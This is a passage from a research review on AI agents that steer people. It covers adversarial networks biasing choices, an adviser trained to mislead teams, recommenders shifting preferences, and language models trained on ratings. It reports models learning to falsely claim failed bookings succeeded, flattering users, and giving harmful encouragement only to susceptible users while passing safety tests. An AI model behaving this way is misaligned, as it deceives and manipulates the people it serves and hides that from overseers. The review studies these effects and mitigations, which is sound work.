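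In simulations, the adversary steered choices toward the target square in several ways. It began by rewarding that square steadily, then did so less often to save rewards for later. If the simulated person chose the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target square more often again. Some simulated people tried the other square once, found nothing and went straight back, so the adversary placed a reward there just after they had left.

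The adversary had much less control in the go/no-go task. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar for a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and this version received no information about how the person was responding. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. This caused about two extra errors per person. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it doesn't cover the least attentive people.

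### One method with two aims

The trust game has ten rounds. In each, a person receives 20 units of money and may send some to a partner, here the adversary. The researchers triple that amount, and the adversary decides how much of the tripled sum to return. If the person sends 10 units, the adversary receives 30. If the adversary then returns 10, both players have 20 units, but if it returns nothing, the person has 10 and the adversary has 30.

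Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible. People generally sent more after a generous repayment, so this adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It had information about when the game would end, so it could delay losing people's trust until few rounds remained.

The other adversary's only reward came after the last round:

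reward = −|adversary's total earnings − person's total earnings|

The adversary trained to equalise earnings also needed people's trust. Someone who sends fewer than 5 units ends the round with more than the adversary, even if it repays nothing, so it could equalise earnings only by getting cautious people to send more. Like the other version, it made high repayments early on, but later it repaid in proportion to what people sent. Both versions used the same fitted network and differed only in the reward the researchers chose.

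### How well a fitted model transfers to new people

In the choice task, the adversary got simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for real people it had not encountered before. In the trust game, it also did slightly worse with real people than with simulated ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the training and test groups may have differed.

Another possible cause is that the adversary leads people into situations that rarely arise in ordinary play, for which the network has little training data. To limit this problem, Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small, using ten numbers for the summary in the choice task and three in the trust game. They also suggest repeating the process by adding the new people's choices to the training data and fitting the network again.

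The choice of training tasks may matter more than the amount of data. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) compared a network trained on deliberately chosen tasks with one trained on randomly chosen tasks. The network trained on deliberately chosen tasks predicted people's choices more closely in two new sequences, although the other had 33% more data. Two sequences are too few to establish how general the advantage is.

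A model of the wrong kind of learner is of little use. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's payoff by the error-correcting rule and usually picks the higher. They then swapped the simulated opponents:

| Adversary trained against | Target choices by simulated people | Target choices by simulated Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
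| Simulated people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Simulated Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

### The choice-engineering competition

The choice task and its limits came from a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to submit reward schedules that would bias people towards one option. They wanted to know whether quantitative models of learning would steer people better than rules of thumb from psychology. Entrants in the static track fixed the whole schedule in advance, while those in the dynamic track wrote a program that responded to each choice.

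Their own simulations suggested that a model of learning could help steer choices if it was accurate. A simple schedule, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last, got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule designed for Q-learning reached 64%, and a dynamic one 70%. But schedules designed for a different model of learning reached 53% and 52%, worse than the simple schedule.

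*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes RaCaS, the best entry with real people. This hand-written program was based on the idea that people like to discover patterns, and it didn't use a quantitative model of learning. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If someone tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The program placed many of the other option's rewards on trials when a committed person would be collecting a predictable reward from the target.

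People chose the target over the other option 69.8% of the time (Cohen's d = 1.16, a large effect). RaCaS beat every other entry in a competition with 3,521 participants. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues can't say whether people liked the predictability itself, the sense of control or something else about the pattern.

The static track's results are less clear. According to *Beyond intuition*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the organisers' findings, the most effective schedule used CATIE, a psychological model that combines several habits, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. It significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. This ranking must cover only the static track, because RaCaS beat every static entry. But in *Behind RaCaS*, one of the program's designers writes that their best static schedule, based on intuition, reached roughly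 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner.

Fitted networks have no clear advantage over simple psychology in this task. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary and RaCaS both reached about 70% under the same limits, though with different participants. A fixed schedule based on intuition produced about 14 of the 20 percentage points above chance, so comparing the adversary with a 50% baseline may overstate the fitted network's contribution. The network's advantage is that the same method also worked in two other tasks, whereas RaCaS was designed for this one.

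### An adviser that misleads a team

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) tested a fitted model in a setting closer to everyday use of AI. Twenty-five teams of three students answered trivia questions with help from an AI adviser. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the adviser according to whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to correct answers.

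For the first 10 rounds, the adviser was right 75% of the time. For the next 15, it used a model of each team's trust to decide when to mislead it. For 13 teams, the model was a neural network fitted to data on how people assigned trust, and those teams' scores fell significantly (p < 0.01). For the other 12, it was a cognitive model adapted from earlier research, in which trust depends on counts of right and wrong answers. Those teams' scores also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.12).

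The two attacks also differed significantly from each other (p < 0.05), but this isn't a clean comparison of the models. The network-based adviser aimed for the lowest possible team score and planned five rounds ahead. The other adviser's objective included a penalty related to its balance of right and wrong answers, and it planned to the end of the game. The network also predicted the scores and trust of teams left out of its training data more accurately than the cognitive model did, which is better evidence in its favor.

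The study also had no comparison adviser that made the same number of mistakes at random. Scores would presumably have fallen somewhat with any adviser that became less accurate, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the timing of the bad advice.

The need to keep people's trust limits this kind of attack. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that obvious errors make people stop following an AI system, so it can no longer influence them. In their simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective. They also warn that people may check an adviser less after a run of good advice.

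### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted 100 choices or fewer, and nobody could earn more than 50 cents in bonuses from the choice task. People who faced RaCaS found about 25 rewards on average, no better than choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28, so being steered cost the others about three cents. If a bad choice could cost them a month's rent, people might explore more or ask someone else.

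The experiments also gave the algorithms unusual control. Participants could learn about the squares only by clicking on them, whereas shoppers can read reviews or go to another shop. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how choices are presented. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Musaffar and colleagues note that their attack needs immediate, accurate feedback on who was right, which real decisions rarely provide, and believe it would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory.

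Other differences would make steering easier in daily life. A company that wants people to prefer one product doesn't have to make its rivals' products equally rewarding. It may also have years of data on the same customers, whereas these algorithms were used on each person only once. The experiments show that a model fitted to some people can steer others in a closed task, but they don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

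There is some evidence that people recovered during the experiments. RaCaS often had many of the other option's rewards left near the end, and participants who were still willing to explore found them. The teams in Musaffar and colleagues' study learned to distrust the adviser, but only after it had done significant harm. They did not learn to give more weight to their best player, which would have helped them replace the adviser's advice.

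A second opinion from another AI system might not have helped much. Musaffar and colleagues gave the records of the same games, including the students' discussions, to several language models from 2024 and early 2025 and asked them to assign the trust points. The attacks significantly lowered every model's score.

None of these experiments tested the effect of an explicit warning. Musaffar and colleagues told students to form their own opinion of the adviser, but did not warn them that it might mislead them. Dezfouli and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, so their study can't show whether people kept preferring the target option after the adversary stopped arranging the rewards.

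## When reward favours predictable or compliant partners

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered people because its designers rewarded it for doing so. An agent rewarded only for performing well on a task can also gain from changing its partner. If the agent can make its partner easier to predict or please, the reward will favour the actions that do so.

### A bonus for keeping the partner's strategy fixed

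One method rewards this openly. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, introduced SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent). Like LILI, it uses a record of the last round to predict the partner's latent strategy, z, for the next. It then adds a second reward:

- stability reward = −(distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies)
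- total reward = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

The weight β was 0.5 in the main experiments. In most tasks SILI sorted strategies into a few categories, so the stability reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed.

A partner who keeps to one strategy makes the robot's learning problem easier, because the robot needs only one good response. If the partner keeps switching, the robot has to learn how one strategy leads to another and find a good response to each. Wang and colleagues give the example of a volleyball that drops between two teammates. A player who steps back lets the other know to take the ball, and no longer has to guess who will go for it.

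The bonus also keeps the robot stabilising its partner early on, before doing so improves task reward. Suppose a detour keeps the partner's strategy fixed but lowers task reward by 0.3 points, and the robot hasn't yet learned how to exploit a fixed strategy. A robot rewarded only for the task gives up the detour. With β at 0.5, the weighted task loss is 0.15 points and the detour avoids a stability penalty of 0.5, so the robot keeps taking it.

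Wang and colleagues tested SILI on seven simulated tasks, four of them versions of the same chase:

| Task | What kept the partner's strategy fixed |
|---|---|
| Chasing a hidden target on a circle (four versions) | Ending the round outside the circle |
| Overtaking a slower car | Moving into the left lane early enough for the driver to react |
| Reaching for one of three hidden goals with a robot arm | Ending the round with the hand above a set height |
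| Finding a goal from a speaker's signals | Passing close to the speaker |

SILI did about as well as an oracle that could see the partner's strategy, and in the speaker task it did better. It was the only method that learned to avoid every collision when overtaking. In the speaker task, SILI had learned the detour by about round 250 and kept making it. LILI started making the detour at about round 1,250 but stopped after its task reward fell.

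In a chase with three possible targets, SILI did best with the weight β between 0.4 and 0.8. It never stabilised the target at lower weights and neglected the chase at higher ones.

All of the partners were simulated, and each followed a rule that allowed the robot to keep the partner's strategy from changing. In most tasks, every strategy was equally good for the robot, so it lost nothing by settling on one. Parekh and colleagues later found that SILI lost its advantage when the partner's rule kept changing. People may be harder to stabilise, and they may object to it. A driver whom SILI has taught to keep right might have preferred another lane, but neither part of the reward would reflect that preference.

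### An incentive nobody wrote down

An agent doesn't need a stability bonus to profit from a more predictable partner. Suppose a kitchen robot makes one drink each morning and earns 1 point if it matches what its owner wants. The owner wants coffee 60% of the time and tea otherwise, so a robot that always makes coffee averages 0.6 points. It could instead spend five mornings making terrible tea, earning nothing. After that, the owner asks for coffee 95% of the time. Over N mornings, the totals are:

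- leave the tea alone: 0.6 × N
- spoil the tea first: 0.95 × (N − 5)

| Mornings | Leave the tea alone | Spoil the tea first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.00 | 4.75 |
| 13 | 7.80 | 7.60 |
| 14 | 8.40 | 8.55 |
| 20 | 12.00 | 14.25 |

Spoiling the tea pays from 14 mornings on. If it raised the match rate only to 70%, it would take 36 mornings to pay.

The reward doesn't depend on what the owner wanted before the robot interfered. An owner who used to enjoy tea two mornings in five has nearly given it up, and the robot's score for service has risen as a result. The robot doesn't need any concept of spoiling to find this policy. It can do so by trial and error, just as LILI learned to steer its partner. Tian and colleagues' simulated robot similarly changed its operators' goals, although its reward didn't include them.

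### Recommenders that change their users

A recommender system chooses which articles or videos to show people. If its score depends on predicting what they will click, it can raise that score by learning their tastes or by making their tastes easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning algorithm will make people's tastes easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the algorithm does not act on it, and shows that a routine change in training can cause the algorithm to start doing so.

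Their simplest test with rewards is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Move now | Reward if it defected last time | Reward if it cooperated last time |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more now but a full point less in the next round. An agent that learns only from its present reward should therefore defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future circumstances, which its designers meant to prevent.

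Simple learners passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although each still adjusted using only its present reward. Learners that happened to cooperate often had higher scores when the training compared them, so it copied them. This happened more with larger populations and more frequent copying.

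Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, usually until a single type dominated. Because the simulation assumed that seeing a topic makes people more interested in it, it can show that the training method increased the change, but not how much real readers would change.

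Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a long-horizon recommender, which maximised engagement over time, with a short-sighted one, which considered only the next choice. Simulated users with certain preferences chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Both recommenders drove users towards one such set of preferences, but the long-horizon one did so more strongly.

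The researchers measured the change by scoring the items people chose against three sets of preferences: those they had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. The last two rows of the table show recommenders that the researchers also rewarded for doing well on the second and third scores.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
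|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised for shifts | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but from items that had no value to users under their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, and they note that this won't be true everywhere.

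### Language models that pick out susceptible users

Ratings from users create a similar incentive for chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of the scenarios, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

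In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the model's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It thus earned higher ratings by changing what users did, although Williams and colleagues call their set-up for this scenario unrealistic.

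The best-known result comes from therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use or violence. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It didn't have to change these users, since they already rewarded this behaviour.

An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and careful advice 20% of the time, while other users approve of harmful encouragement 10% of the time and careful advice 80% of the time.

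| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Careful advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2%, careful advice for the rest | 80.2% |

Training favours the third policy even though it raises average approval by only 1.4 percentage points. A developer who sees only the average might interpret the rise as a small improvement in quality.

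Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

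These experiments all used simulated users, and running most of the scenarios on real users would be unethical. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a few real users give similar feedback.

### Evidence from deployed assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse by weakening the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

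OpenAI's checks before release failed much as Williams and colleagues' simulations would lead one to expect. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The episode shows a deployed model becoming more agreeable after training on ratings, but not that it targeted susceptible users or changed what anyone wanted.

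*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined how users rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Where there were signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings were still above average for distorted beliefs, but far below average for distorted value judgements or actions. People may notice a bad decision more readily than a false belief, in which case a reward based on ratings would discourage some kinds of harm and encourage others. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated better replies.

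A reward for keeping people talking could have similar effects. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. They also continued longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may both talk longer and prompt such messages.

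One randomised trial shows that training on users' behaviour can change how real people use a chatbot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) compared a model trained this way with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while the time they spent in conversation didn't change. The paper also reports that its combined training signal made users more appreciative and less likely to disagree. That could mean the replies were better or the users had become more compliant, and retention figures can't show which.

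*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is the closest parallel to the spoiled tea, because an AI with this effect makes its main alternative, human interaction, less attractive. The researchers compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives and, in two of the studies, also with one that challenged people's views. They designed the first AI to be agreeable, so they tested how agreement affects people, not whether a reward would lead an AI to agree with them.

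Other evidence suggests that chatbots don't always create lasting habits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to a companion chatbot each day and others played word games. Four weeks after the study, 14 of the 65 respondents from the chatbot group said they had used the chatbot again, while 40 of the 65 from the word-game group said they had played the games again.

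### Shorter horizons

The simplest remedy is to limit how much future reward the agent counts. A kitchen robot that plans 13 mornings ahead has no reason to spoil the tea. If it plans indefinitely but discounts reward by a factor γ per morning, spoiling the tea increases its total discounted reward only when γ is above about 0.91.

A short horizon also removes the reason to do useful things whose benefits come later, such as teaching someone. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the ordinary short-sighted recommender got 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one. It still shifted users' preferences, because showing people what they currently like can change them even if the recommender gains nothing from the change. In Krueger and colleagues' work, population-based training made short-sighted learners act as if the future mattered.

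Short horizons can also make flattery worse. Williams and colleagues' conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and a false report of a successful flight booking gets a thumbs-up before the user finds out it is false. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage answers that people soon regret, but the longer horizon also gives a model more to gain from changing what satisfies people.

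Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the incentive hidden from learners by moving them between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefited whichever learner came next. This "context swapping" nearly eliminated the problem in their simple tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

### Penalties for changing preferences

Under Carroll and colleagues' penalty, a recommender still plans over a long horizon but gains less from shifting users' preferences. It scores a video by adding its value under the user's resulting tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had after a random feed. Suppose a user starts out valuing a cooking video at 5 points and an angry political video at 1, and would value them at 4 and 2 after a random feed. If the recommender shifts the user's tastes until the political video is worth 8, that video scores 8 + 1 + 2 = 11.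 If it leaves the user's tastes alone, the cooking video scores 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. The penalised recommender therefore shows the cooking video, although it gets less engagement.

In the simulation, the penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but it might matter to a company that depends on advertising. The penalised short-sighted recommender had higher engagement, at 6.20, but protected users' starting preferences less well.

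The penalty also requires predicting how preferences would develop under a recommender nobody has used yet. The researchers trained a neural network to do this from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It ranked the long-horizon recommenders correctly but overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised one, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. Predictions for real people would be harder to check, since nobody can observe their preferences directly.

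A penalty like this applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who discovers a love of opera has moved away from their starting preferences, and perhaps from those a random feed would have produced. Carroll and colleagues accept this because they consider it safer to penalise some harmless changes than to let a recommender cause harmful ones.

### Removing the gain from influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, don't penalise change. They train the agent so that it gains nothing from causing it. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's preferences or political beliefs might qualify. The agent then scores each possible action as follows:

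score = total reward if the agent takes the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have after a default action

The agent still counts reward from the action's other effects, but not anything it would gain by changing the delicate part. In the tea example, the robot would calculate that its owner will want coffee 60% of the time whatever it does. Over 20 mornings, spoiling the tea would score 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, and leaving it alone would score 0.6 × 20 = 12. Spoiling the tea always scores 3 points less, however far ahead the robot plans.

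Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay in the way, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route. Likewise, a recommender of this kind would not try to narrow someone's tastes, but if they narrowed for some other reason, it would still recommend things to suit them.

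The researchers tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. It slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Interests still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when recommendations were random. The method removes the agent's incentive to change people but doesn't prevent side effects. If the articles that interest a user most also happen to radicalise them, the recommender may radicalise that user even with no incentive to do so.

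The method is also hard to apply to people. To calculate the score, designers need a model of how the agent's actions affect the person and how the person would have changed without them. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish this, although designers can calculate it in a simulation or by making further assumptions. Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If they include an operator's beliefs, a robot arm would no longer gain anything by correcting them, so it would have no reason to teach the operator.

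## Whether people notice and accept being steered

Penalties and path-specific objectives let designers limit how far an agent steers people. The people themselves may also limit it, if they notice the steering and object. Studies of this measure four different things:

- **Noticing:** whether people realise that their own behaviour has changed.
- **Attribution:** whether they think the agent caused the change.
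- **Aim:** whether they know what the agent was trying to achieve.
- **Approval:** whether they accept what the agent did, either at the time or once they understand it.

People can notice that their behavior has changed without realizing that an agent caused the change or intended it, and knowing all this doesn't settle whether they will accept it. Suppose a driverless car merges firmly every morning so that drivers will learn to yield, and a commuter has started leaving a gap for it. The commuter may notice the change but put it down to being in less of a hurry, or may attribute it to the car but think the car's sensors are faulty. A commuter who works out what the car is doing may resent it or welcome the smoother traffic, and one who never noticed may be furious to find out.

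### Noticing a change and tracing it to the agent

In Tian and colleagues' study, learners gave a robot arm better commands but didn't rate their own performance any higher. By contrast, drivers who encountered an unpredictable car in Sagheb and colleagues' study said they had changed their inputs because of what the car was doing. The drivers were asked in a single question whether they had changed their inputs and whether the car was the reason, so a low score could mean either that a driver hadn't changed their inputs or that they had changed them for some other reason.

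Asking people what they intend to do can also change what they do. Newman, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, therefore tried to detect a change of mind without asking. Each of 99 people chose from three bins of unfamiliar sweets, and a robot arm handed them the bin they picked. An eye tracker recorded where they looked while deciding, and the researchers used this to estimate which bin they preferred. People could keep the sweets, so they had a reason to choose the ones they wanted.

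The arm stayed still during the first two choices. Before the third, it moved towards the bin that a person seemed to like most, moved towards the one they seemed to like least, or stayed still, with 33 people in each group. When it moved towards the apparent favourite, 42% of people chose that bin, compared with 33% when it stayed still. The difference was not significant, and neither was the effect of moving towards the apparent least favourite. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more, so it can't rule out a moderate influence.

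The eye-tracking estimate was also weak. It identified the right bin 44% of the time in the second round, but did no better than chance in the third round among people for whom the arm stayed still. Newman and colleagues report that people chose the bin the arm moved towards more often when it was their apparent favourite than when it was their least-liked bin (p = .028). However, people would choose a true favourite more often wherever the arm moved, and the published test statistic of 0.242 is far too small to give that p-value.

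Afterwards, 58 of the 66 people who had seen the arm move named its movement as the difference between rounds. They had noticed the robot's behaviour, but not necessarily any change in their own. Other studies also find that people easily recognise what an agent is doing. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), participants rated an AI assistant's unprompted help 5.62 on average for how anticipatory it was, compared with 3.46 for reactive help.

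In a comment about the robot arm, one person said they felt it "wanted" them to take the middle bin and had switched from their original choice because of this. They noticed the robot's effect on their choice, but were mistaken in thinking it had a preference between the bins. Another person said the robot had influenced them but that they would have chosen the same sweet anyway. Comments were optional, so we can't tell from them how many people reconsidered. Six years later, *Visual Proactivity* (2026) still describes the potential of visual cues to shape people's decisions as largely unexplored.

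People may also get the direction of influence wrong, as those who praised NestRL for adapting to them may have done.

### Working out the agent's aim

People can be confident that they understand an agent and still be wrong about its goal. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, asked ten volunteers to balance a pole on a moving cart using a keyboard, while a virtual robot also pushed the cart. The robot earned reward for keeping the pole upright and for getting the person to do the balancing. One version of the robot always helped, while the other began by unbalancing the pole so that the person would take over.

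The second version worked as intended. People spent more of the time controlling the cart (p < .001), although the pole stayed upright for less of it (p < .05). Their survey answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Statement | Robot that always helped | Robot that unbalanced the pole | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 | .38 |
| The robot wanted to keep the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | < .001 |
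| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 | < .01 |

People knew that they had adapted and connected this with the robot. They felt they understood both robots about equally well, but doubted that keeping the pole upright was part of the second robot's objective, although it was. They were partly right, because one of the two questions used to measure this doubt was whether the robot's objective differed from their own, and its objective also included getting them to do the work. The survey had no question about whether they minded being steered. The statistical tests treated each person's two answers on a topic as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

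The unbalancing robot exploited what Losey and Sadigh call trust, the assumption that a robot acts only to get its job done and not to influence anyone. Their theory suggests that giving up this assumption only sometimes protects people. In one example, a person and a robot set a table in two trips. Each gains a point for every plate on the table but loses points for carrying plates, with more than double the penalty for carrying two at once. If the robot brings one plate on the first trip, the person may conclude that carrying is hard for it and bring two on the second. A suspicious person realises that the robot may be trying to give this impression.

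| Person's score | Has little idea how hard carrying is for the robot | Is fairly sure that it is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting person | 2 | 2 |
| Suspicious person | 2 | 4 |

Only a suspicious person who already knows something about the robot avoids being steered. The robot can't fool them, so it carries all four plates. A suspicious person with little idea of its abilities can't tell a real limit from a pretended one. A general warning that an agent may steer people might therefore help little unless it also describes the agent's goals or abilities.

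Checking whether an agent's statements are true may not reveal its aim. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing what to disclose, even if all of it is true.

### Telling people what they are dealing with

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019) that telling people they are dealing with a machine can change how they respond to it. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online, about half with another person and half with a learning program. The program rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about whether their partner was human, and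 told the rest the opposite.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with a human partner. But believing that the partner was a program lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the program's advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that they were playing with a bot and that people do better if they treat it like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

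The result is weaker evidence about steering than it appears, because the label "bot" also lowered cooperation with human partners. People were reacting to the label, not to anything a program had done. Participants never learned what strategy the program used or that it was trying to make them cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues' participants saw no such label, so their refusal to reward extortion was a response to how their partner played.

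Some of the drop may also have come from the program. People who knew they were playing a program defected more, which lowered the program's expectations and made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

A program can't ask people for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a program. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people would instead have to agree in advance to a general policy. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, but note that hiding the fact that a partner is a machine may conflict with respect and dignity in a way that blind auditions don't.

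A learner could consent to being steered without knowing when it will happen. For example, they could agree that a robot arm will sometimes exaggerate its quirks, although this might make the exaggerations less effective.

### Which deceptions people excuse

People can consider a robot's behaviour deceptive without disapproving of it. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to each read one of three short stories. In one, a robot carer lies to an elderly woman, letting her believe that her dead husband is alive. In another, a robot housekeeper secretly records the guests in a rented home. In the third, a robot working in a shop expresses pain while helping to move something heavy.

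| Robot's behaviour | How deceptive (0 to 100) | Approval (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about the husband | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Recording guests | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Expressing pain | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Readers thought the lie and the expressions of pain were about equally deceptive, but their average approval differed by 62 points. Many justified the lie as a way to prevent harm or spare the woman's feelings. Approval may depend on who benefits from the deception. If so, people might more readily excuse an arm that exaggerates its lag to teach them than a car that tries to slow them down.

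The stories also show why a question about attribution should ask who was responsible. In the recording story, 111 of 161 readers said the home's owner or manager had also been deceptive. In the story about the husband, 79% named nobody besides the robot.

These readers judged a story about someone else that told them what the robot was doing, so their answers can't show whether they would have noticed the deception themselves or approved of it afterwards. Rosero and colleagues also used only one story for each kind of deception, so readers may have responded to the grieving woman more than to the robot's lie. When asked which behaviour they had been rating, only 60% to 72% of readers explicitly named the intended one. Rosero says in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) that in-person or simulated interactions would probably give more insight into how people perceive such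 robots.

### What a single session misses

Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 15 people in which a robot became less able to change their course as they grew familiar with it.

A longer classroom study found that different responses can also change at different times. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams who worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy over five weekly sessions, each with about ten minutes of team chat. In nine teams, Alex questioned quick agreement and raised other perspectives. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions.

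| Response | Supportive Alex compared with questioning Alex | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Social language in replies to Alex | More from the first session, with no later growth | .095 |
| Rating of Alex's helpfulness | Lower in every session | < .001 |
| Rating of the team's collaboration | Lower at the start, higher by the end | .015 |

After one session, teams with the questioning version of Alex gave higher ratings to both their collaboration and Alex's helpfulness. By the last session, teams with the supportive version rated their collaboration higher but still found Alex less helpful. A one-session study would have missed this change, and a survey that measures only whether people like an agent could miss it too.

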